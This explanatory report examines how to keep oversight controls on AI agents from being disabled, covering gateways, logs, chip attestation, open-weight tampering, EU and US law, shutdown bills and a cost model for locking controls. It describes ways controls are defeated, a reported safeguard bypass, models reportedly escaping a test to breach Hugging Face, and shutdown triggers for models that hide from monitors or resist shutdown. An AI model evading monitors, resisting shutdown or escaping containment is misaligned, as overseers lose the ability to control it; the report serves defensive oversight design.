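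Separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can complete it alone. The agencies apply this mostly to AI agents, with one reading data, another acting and a third coordinating. A company needs to apply it to people as well. In the invoice company, the finance team could run the agent, the security team could own the rules on payments, and an auditor could hold the log. A finance manager who wanted to loosen a rule would have to persuade a security officer, who could change the rule but could not submit a payment or erase the record of the change. A firm with four employees cannot separate the roles as fully, and may have to ask its accountant or bank to hold one.

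The check on payments should also run outside the agent's own process, meaning the running program. If the check is a few lines in the agent's code, anybody who can edit the code can delete them, and the agent may be able to as well. The company can instead put the check in a gateway on another machine, under an account that neither the clerk nor the agent can use. When the agent asks to pay a supplier £900, the gateway compares the request with the rules and, if it passes, adds the password for the payment system and sends the request on. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends using a go-between in this way because the agent never sees the password.

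A gateway is useful only if nothing can bypass it, so the NCSC wants organisations to block network connections by default and allow only the few that a task needs. It describes four levels of restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on site. The invoice agent would fall between these, on a machine that could reach only the gateway and the model. If a developer rewrote the agent's code to skip the check, the machine still could not connect directly to the payment system. The NCSC also warns that an agent may discover a flaw in its isolation, so it recommends using several layers and testing them regularly.

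Short-lived credentials can work as an interlock. Suppose the agent's digital pass expires after ten minutes, and the issuing service renews it only if the monitor is running. Anybody who shuts down the monitor then also stops the agent within ten minutes, even if nobody notices. A stolen pass also soon becomes useless. The NCSC advises the shortest workable lifetime, and the six agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment they are needed. However, a fault in the issuing service halts every agent that depends on it.

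A log is harder to protect, because someone who controls the machine it is stored on can usually delete the file. The company can at least make changes detectable. For each new entry, the logging program computes a short code called a hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry, so if someone later alters entry 3, the recorded hashes from entry 3 onward no longer match. A person with full control could recompute the whole chain, so every few minutes the program also sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as the auditor, whose copy would not match a rewritten log.

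Even an unaltered log can fail to reveal an attack. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody is alarmed, because the log accurately shows a trusted agent taking actions it had permission to take. The agencies therefore advise using several independent monitors and comparing their results. They also say that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should have to approve any request to delete one.

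| Measure for the invoice agent | What it makes difficult | Who can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security team owns the payment rules | A clerk or finance manager loosening a rule | A security officer, until the auditor notices |
| Gateway on a separate machine | Removing the check by editing the agent | The gateway's administrator |
| Network closed by default | Reaching the payment system another way | The network administrator, or an agent that finds a flaw |
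| Passes that last ten minutes | Running the agent with the monitor off | Whoever runs the issuing service |
| Chained log with outside copies | Changing the record unseen | Whoever can stop entries from being written |

The last column of the table may list the same person five times. If the gateway, the network rules, the issuing service and the log all sit in one cloud account, the account's chief administrator, or a thief with that administrator's password, can defeat every control in the table. The company can keep the log in a second account with a different owner, and require two people for any use of the highest level of access in either account.

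The agent must still be easy to stop. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at once by ending the program and cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model. In the invoice company, the clerk's pause button could make the gateway refuse all requests.

The agencies' joint guidance is expert advice and reports no trials, so it does not show how often these methods stop a determined employee. The agencies seem to consider the methods insufficient, since they recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this recommendation literally would hesitate to let an agent pay invoices.

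A company's own controls also cannot bind the company. Two approvers who report to the same director may both do as the director asks. A control meant to restrain management has to belong to someone else, such as the model's provider or the bank. For example, a daily payment limit that the bank enforces would still apply after any change the company made to its own systems.

### When the operator has the weights

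A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable computers run the model without the developer's involvement.

A filter that a developer publishes with a model's weights is a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs, so an operator can run the model without it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for users who have the model, and add that nobody can centrally monitor or recall copies of the model. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own computers, so it could withdraw an update in April 2025 after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published and which had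 more than three million downloads a month.

If the invoice company ran a downloaded model behind its gateway, the gateway would restrain the clerk as before, but the model's developer could no longer impose a monitoring layer or a kill switch on the company.

Researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights. A finished model can be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but an operator can undo this with further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) weakened the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, including several with added defences.

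Keeping a model from learning something lasts longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on the missing subject to see whether the knowledge would come back. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps (small adjustments to the weights) of such training, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

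In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard costs less than $100 for somebody who already has suitable data and the skill to use it. They consider about 10,000 training steps enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present that as an amount of training the models withstood. Either way, the cost would not deter a serious attacker, though the difficulty of finding the data might.

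Maiwald and colleagues tested models that work with proteins instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their other predictions. Further training restored the lost ability at every model size they tried. Restoring it in the largest model, which has three billion weights, cost about $80 in computing time. The smaller models cost less to restore, so a much larger one might cost more, but nobody has shown how far that trend continues.

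Developers can combine filtering with training that pushes a model away from dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, made one adjustment that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. With filtering alone, their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to reach the level of a model trained on everything. With the extra adjustments, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The model was slightly worse at general tasks and lost more in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

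The advantage over filtering grew with the model's size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, which is encouraging. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen novels' worth of text, or about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different models, subjects and tests.

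A developer also cannot prove that a model will resist tampering by showing what was left out of its training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical counterexample in which a model's weights hold no information about the removed data, yet the model recovers the unwanted behaviour in a single step. The example is artificial, and real models may be far more resistant, but developers still have to test their resistance by attacking them. Those tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of.

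Filtering is more useful against accidents. Companies often train a downloaded model a little further on their own documents, which can accidentally remove safeguards that the developer added late in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, ordinary further training on unrelated text did not bring back the filtered knowledge, so a company could adapt such a model to its invoices without undoing the protection. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering protects less when an agent can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often find the information anyway.

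Filtering training data can only remove knowledge. Casper and colleagues find that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not well for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. An invoice agent needs to know how to pay people, so that knowledge has to stay. No choice of training documents would keep its operator from switching off the approval step.

### Controls in the chip

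Anyone with a large model's weights still needs powerful chips to run it, so a control inside the chip could restrict an operator who owns everything else. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 Representative Bill Foster and Senator Tom Cotton backed a proposed Chip Security Act in the US Congress. It would require location checks on exported AI chips. Other proposals go further, with chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep running or that someone could disable remotely.

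All of these depend on the chip being able to prove something about itself to a distant checker. The usual method is called attestation:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, the basic software that controls it.
3. The checker sends the chip a random number.
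4. The chip signs the random number and the hash with its secret key, and sends them back.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved firmware.

The random number prevents the owner from recording a correct reply and replaying it later. A correct reply shows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware, but not what the chip is being used for, since the arithmetic behind an invoice agent looks much like that behind a tool for fraud. The six cybersecurity agencies recommend that AI agents similarly have to prove they are running the expected code.

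A chip can give some evidence of its location in the same way, if the checker times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A slow reply proves very little, because networks are often slow. An owner who has moved the chip somewhere forbidden can also choose not to reply.

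Attestation protects against an owner who can change only the software. Someone with laboratory equipment might extract the secret key and use it to forge answers. Whoever controls the maker's signing keys could approve different firmware, and a government could order the maker to do so. The feature would not affect chips already sold without it or models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

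NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes built-in controls. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's chips are also in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. If the chips had a built-in way to disable them, anyone who stole the means of using it could disable them all. Software can be repaired after a break-in, but a weakness in the hardware may last as long as the chip. NVIDIA called such features "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers. It had a commercial reason to speak up in August 2025, because Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in the H20, a chip it was about to sell in China. But the danger is real, as the former employee who immobilised more than a hundred cars in Texas needed only a colleague's login.

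Supporters of chip controls can reply that this argument fits some proposals much better than others. NVIDIA objects to switches that work "without user knowledge and consent", but a law could require chip makers to tell every buyer about a location check and publish how it works. Someone who stole the keys to such a check could fake a chip's location but not turn off a hospital scanner. Congress could also limit the requirement to chips made for data centres.

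The reply is convincing for a check that only reports, but much less convincing for a licence or a remote off switch, because an attacker or a fault could stop a great many machines at once. But a check that only reports has no effect on an owner who ignores it, unless someone else responds when the chip doesn't answer, for instance by refusing to sell that owner more chips. If the chip itself shuts down when it fails to answer, the location check is a kill switch, and NVIDIA's objection applies in full.

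## What does the law require, and who may order a shutdown?

European law already directs makers to prefer design to warnings, although its main duties for high-risk AI have not started to apply. US lawmakers have concentrated instead on whether anyone can shut down a powerful model in an emergency, and who may order it. Neither European nor US lawmakers have paid much attention to employees who switch off oversight controls.

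### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow something close to the hierarchy of controls. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add measures to control the remaining risks, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If a provider knows that clerks tend to switch off approvals at the end of the month, and a feasible design would prevent this, it cannot rely on a warning in the manual alone.

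Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires monitoring, override and stop functions. The provider can build measures for these into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The Act therefore requires the provider to decide, before selling the system, whether a particular control should be locked.

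Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to pause an agent arguably lacks that authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. A provider or large deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

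A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties. Removing a built-in approval step could count as such a modification if the provider had not planned for it and the system no longer met the Act's requirements. But if the provider supplied an off switch for that step, it probably planned for the change, and it would have to justify offering the switch.

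These duties have two large gaps for AI agents, in timing and in coverage. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The rules also don't cover every agent, because an agent is not high-risk just because it acts by itself. Most high-risk systems are either safety components of regulated products or used in one of eight listed areas, such as education and employment. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so Articles 9, 14 and 26 would probably not apply to the invoice agent. They would apply if the company used the same agent to rank job applicants.

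Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, since companies buy agents to supervise them less. A stop button helps if somebody is watching when the agent goes wrong, but an agent that works through the night can meet the requirement for a button with nobody there to press it.

European regulators have a power close to a shutdown order. National market surveillance authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents blur the line between the national authorities' responsibilities and the Commission's, which could delay action. They also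 warn that governments struggle to hire the experts they would need.

### Stricter rules for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, goes further on tampering. It requires guards that are not easy to bypass and a record of changes to software. Makers must also identify the software and data on which a machine's safety depends, and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". That phrase is not limited to outsiders, so if a warehouse robot has a speed limit set in software, the maker has to protect it against a shift manager who wants to raise it as well as against a hacker.

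A 1989 European directive, put into effect by national laws, also requires workers not to disconnect, change or remove safety devices arbitrarily. A machinist who leaves a spare key in a door switch may be breaking the law, and so may the maker of a switch that accepts any key. The AI Act has no matching rule for an office clerk. It puts its duties on the deployer, which would have to rely on its own staff rules.

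### Who pays when somebody removes the guard?

Product liability law determines whether an injured person can claim compensation from a product's maker. In the United States, it comes mostly from court decisions and varies by state. Courts usually distinguish a defective design, where a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer, from a failure to warn, where better instructions would have done so. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, if a warning would leave a significant part of a risk in place, the maker should generally design out the risk where it can reasonably do so. An earlier version let makers assume that people would read and heed a warning.

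Both kinds of claim can arise when somebody removes a guard, and New York's courts have treated them very differently. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the design, even though it could have foreseen the change, because it had sold a safe machine and the employer had altered it.

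In *Liriano v. Hobart*, New York's highest court ruled in 1998 that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn even where the removal of a guard ruled out a claim about the design. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old in his first week at a Bronx grocery shop, lost a hand and part of his forearm while feeding meat into a grinder made in 1961. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but the shop had removed it. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart began adding one to its machines in 1962, after learning that many customers took the guard off. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against Hobart in 1999. The jury had assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the shop, and a second jury found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

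Hobart argued that anybody could see a meat grinder was dangerous. The appeals court answered that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the job. A new worker who has never seen the guard may not know that one exists. Similarly, a clerk who joins the invoice company after somebody has switched off the monitor cannot know that it should be on unless the screen shows it.

New York's courts have made an exception to these rulings for products whose makers meant them to be usable without the safety feature, so a maker that fits a guard and adds a label may still be liable if someone removes the guard. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the overhead guard on a forklift truck was designed to be removable, and the court let a claim about the design go ahead. An AI control with an off switch in the settings menu looks more like that guard than like the gate with a hole cut in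 it. The comparison has limits because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and product liability law rarely covers purely financial losses such as a payment to a fraudster.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes the first of these doubts. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Under its preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble also treats some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine user losing concentration. If a product is defective, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as an employer's, does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person.

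That is a strong incentive to build a control in, but only where an AI system could injure somebody or damage private property. The directive compensates individuals, not companies, and excludes property used only for business. If the invoice agent paid a fraudster, the company would have to seek compensation under its contract with the provider.

### Eighteen days without two models

The question of who may order a shutdown became urgent in the United States on Friday 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Some customers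 reached the models through Amazon's cloud business, and LBC reports that Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

The government and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the government issued the order only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, all of which were already known and could be found with other companies' public models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, which made it hard for outsiders to judge between these accounts.

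Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users, and four days later it lifted the controls, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day, DW reported. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the government does not always need an order to restrict access.

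If the invoice agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday evening. The order was not addressed to the company, which would have received no notice. Its approval rules and pause button would still have worked but would have had nothing to control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies had built such models into internal tools and agents that pass requests on automatically, so some may have had to search for everything that depended on them.

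A shutdown switch held by the provider protects the public from a customer who would rather keep a dangerous model running, but it also exposes every customer to decisions made by others. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so the problem was much smaller for customers who could move to one of them. To move safely, the invoice company would need to have tested its agent on a second model beforehand and checked that the payment rules and the monitor still worked.

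### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the order, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would explicitly authorize the government to order shutdowns. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" in June. It also cites a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

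The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to very large systems and companies. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices. The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year. The invoice company would be far too small, but its model's provider might be covered.

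A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

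The department could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, the system's concealing itself from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out, keep the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers and no universal switch of its own, which is sensible because such a switch would attract attackers.

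Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that had just reached the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, but the bill waives penalties for minor violations and technical defects if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them.

The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, it could include the invoice agent's attempt to renew a subscription without being asked, if the agent ran on a large enough model. A proportionate order could hardly require a shutdown over that, but the wording leaves the department to decide which cases are serious.

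In other respects the bill may be too narrow. Its sponsors present it as an answer to both the Hugging Face breach and the June case, but its emergency power might not have applied to either. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. That exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines testing as something done in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill also covers a company only if it offers the technology to others, and an unreleased model may not meet that condition. The June case may fall outside the bill because a weakness in a model's safeguards is not clearly an incident until the model has done something.

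In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

### California's plan

In 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers, before they began training the largest models, to have a way to shut them down completely and promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that include a similar requirement and add a power for the state to order a shutdown.

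Under the plan summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would develop "verified" protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and independent organisations would test the models during training, development and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's reserve power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

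According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of an AI model, to order a shutdown. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order when the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

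*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that under the plan, developers would prepare their shutdown protocols with cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training and disabling agents as well as cutting off users. Independent testers would regularly check that a model cannot resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable. Published weights create the same difficulty for any control a developer holds.

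None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### The company's own staff

A shutdown capability is useful only if it works when someone needs it. An engineer might disconnect it because it keeps tripping during maintenance, or a manager might have it removed because an outage would cost too much. The laws and proposals differ in how far they guard against the capability being disabled or removed.

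| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | What the company must provide | Protection against its own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Means for people to oversee, override and stop the system | Indirect, through the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Guards that are hard to bypass, and protected safety software | Yes, whoever does the tampering |
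| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Ability to restrict or shut down the model | None specified |
| California's recommendations | No bill yet | Verified ability to shut down the model | None specified in the governor's summary |

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter them, but that rule concerns unauthorised third parties, not employees with the right password. The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse covers the deployer's staff, such as the clerk who turns off approvals, but is less useful against the provider's own engineers. Under a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most capable ones are expected to plan for insiders, but mainly to prevent the model from being stolen or released, rather than to stop an employee from disabling a monitor.

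The AI Kill Switch Act does not directly address operators who disable shutdown controls. Its first trigger for an emergency order is sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. The bill does not specify who must commit the sabotage, so an engineer who blocked such an instruction could trigger an order, but only after the shutdown had failed. If somebody had quietly removed the shutdown capability months earlier, the company would have broken its duty to maintain it, but the bill requires no routine test that would reveal this. Government inspectors are required to check compliance only after an order. The bill also treats a system that changes its own safety restrictions as out of control only if the developer or operator did not authorise the change, so that clause does not cover a company that decides to loosen the restrictions itself.

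California's plan is stronger here because it includes independent testing. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to build kill switches that their own AIs cannot compromise. This requirement is again aimed at the model, and administrators may still be able to disable such a switch. But an independent tester who tries the switch every few months would discover if either a model or a manager had disabled it.

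A fairly modest law could close the gap by requiring that no single employee be able to disable the shutdown capability, that any attempt leave a record outside that person's control, and that an outsider test the capability at intervals. Guidance for chemical plants and from the cybersecurity agencies already includes parts of this.

### Should governments have this power?

Rozenshtein considers the June order plausible under export law, which can require a licence before a foreigner gets access to technology, even inside the United States. The government can impose this requirement immediately by letter. But using a model over the internet does not give the user a copy of it, and export law has not traditionally covered foreign customers of online software. In January the House passed a separate bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did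 not adequately cover it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these laws unprecedented. Anthropic did not sue, so no court ruled on the matter.

This objection is an argument for a proper statute, and Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair process. But a statute would not settle everything. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. If both the federal bill and California's plan became law, either government could stop a model on its own, because the stricter order would prevail, but both would have to agree to restart it.

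Critics also expect governments to misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the power is far more likely to cause harm or unforeseen problems than to stop an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The R Street Institute asked whether Washington could now switch off an American lab whenever somebody reported a vulnerability, given that all software has them. The June order gives these fears some basis. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, adds that the cut-off hurt people using the models to defend computer systems.

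Supporters can point out that the bill would have ruled out much of this, because it requires a defined incident, consultation with two other parts of the government, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. It gives companies less protection after a wrong order has been issued. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. No answer counts as a refusal, and the order stays in force throughout. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, which has no deadline, so an unjustified shutdown could easily last longer than the 18 days in June. California's plan handles this better by letting a court suspend the order while it considers the case, though a judge could then suspend an order that was needed.

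The bill would give customers no right of appeal of their own, although they may lose more from a shutdown than the provider does. It would entitle them to notice of a shutdown where practicable, and the department could require providers to keep a backup ready. In June, no law required either the notice or the backup.

Thierer's other worry is that a mandatory switch could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. That is hard to dispute, because an agent can do its damage in minutes, while officials have to establish what happened, consult and write to the company. The bill's supporters have a better case if they treat the ability to shut a model down as the main benefit and the government order as a last resort, since companies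 would use the switch themselves long before any official asked. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the bill, notes that no law currently guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down at all.

The minimum requirement may give false comfort, depending on what inspectors check. A company could satisfy the bill for years with a shutdown procedure that nobody had tested, then discover during an emergency that half its customers' agents kept running on unexpired tokens. California's plan would require the company to demonstrate a shutdown to an outsider first.

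## How can a designer decide whether to lock a control?

The AI Act leaves providers of high-risk systems to decide which controls to lock, but gives them no method for deciding. A designer can start by multiplying the share of the time a control is on by the share of dangerous actions it catches while it is on. The result is the share of harm the control prevents, provided that dangerous actions are equally harmful and equally likely at any time.

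Suppose a control catches 89% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's automatic checker did in the company's experiment. Suppose also that it is off 25% of the time, like the permission requests in Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. It would prevent about 67% of the harm (0.75 × 0.89). A cruder control that catches only 80% but is on 98% of the time would prevent about 78% (0.98 × 0.80), and it would need to catch only 68% to match the first.

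HSE, the British safety regulator, similarly distinguishes an industrial safety system's performance, which is whether it can do its job in time, from its availability, which is whether it is ready when needed.

The share of time a control is on is only a rough guide to its availability, which depends on how many of the dangerous actions happen while it is on. If developers switch the first control off mainly in isolated test environments, where only 5% of the dangerous actions occur, it prevents about 85% of the harm, more than the cruder one. If they switch it off when rushing to fix a live system, and half of the dangerous actions occur then, it prevents only about 45%. A designer therefore needs to know when people switch a control off as well as how often.

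### Adding the costs

A control also does harm when it blocks a harmless action. In an invented example, a needless block does one unit of harm, perhaps by wasting a few minutes of a clerk's time. An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous and would each do 100 units of harm. The control catches 90% of the dangerous actions and blocks about 100 harmless ones.

| | Optional, on 75% of the time | Locked on |
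|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions that get through, on average | 3.25 | 1 |
| Harm from those actions | 325 | 100 |
| Cost of needless blocks | 75 | 100 |
| Cost of emergencies | 0 | Unknown |
| Total loss | 400 | 200 plus emergencies |

An emergency here means that the control blocks an action that urgently needs to go ahead, such as paying a haulage firm that is about to stop deliveries. With an optional control, somebody switches it off and the payment goes through. Locking is better only if such emergencies cost less than 200 units in total. The same threshold comes from a short formula:

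break-even cost of emergencies = share of time off × (harm prevented while on − cost of needless blocks)

In the example, this is 0.25 × (900 − 100) = 200. Locking would still be better if there were one emergency costing 150 units, but not if there were two. If an authorised bypass cut the cost of each emergency to 40 units, two would cost 80, and locking would again be better unless running the bypass and the mistakes it let through added more than 120 units.

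Under the formula, a designer could also reduce losses by shortening the time the control spends off instead of locking it. If the control switched itself back on after an hour and was therefore on 95% of the time, the optional version would lose only 240 units. Locking would then be worthwhile only if emergencies caused losses of less than 40 units.

### What changes the answer

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

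| Change to the example | Loss if optional | Loss if locked, before emergencies | Break-even cost of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Each dangerous action does 1,000 units of harm | 3,325 | 1,100 | 2,225 |
| Backups reduce the harm to 20 units each | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| The control wrongly blocks 500 actions | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Half the dangerous actions it detects finish before anyone can stop them | 738 | 650 | 88 |
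| The operator bears little of the harm and keeps the control off | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Whether to lock a control depends heavily on how severe the potential harm is, and harm that can be reversed is less severe. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the checker, because developers can review those edits through version control and recover earlier versions. A payment to a fraudster is much harder to reverse, so the case for locking a check on new bank accounts is stronger.

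The number of needless blocks depends partly on how the designer tunes the control. Anthropic's checker has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags. In tests of an early version, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Both stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

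With those rates in the invented example, locking on the first stage alone would lose about 916 units, hardly better than the 1,000 lost with no control. Using both stages would lose about 210. The first stage alone would be the better choice only if a dangerous action did at least about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. That ratio is very rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases. The designer also chooses how much harm a needless block does. In Claude Code, a refusal usually leads to one retry, whereas ending the session would be far more disruptive.

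Speed affects both the benefit and the harm of locking a control. Locking a monitor on does little good if it raises an alarm only after the money has left the account. But the faster an emergency gets worse, the more harm a lock does while people wait for permission to override it.

The last row shows what can happen when other people bear most of the harm. If the operator bears a tenth of it, the operator loses 100 units with the control off and 110 with it on, so a selfish operator switches it off. Everyone together then loses 1,000 units. This is a strong reason to take the decision away from the operator. However, a maker who locks the control may bear none of the harm from an emergency, and may therefore underestimate it. The people who could suffer from either mistake should have a say in the estimates.

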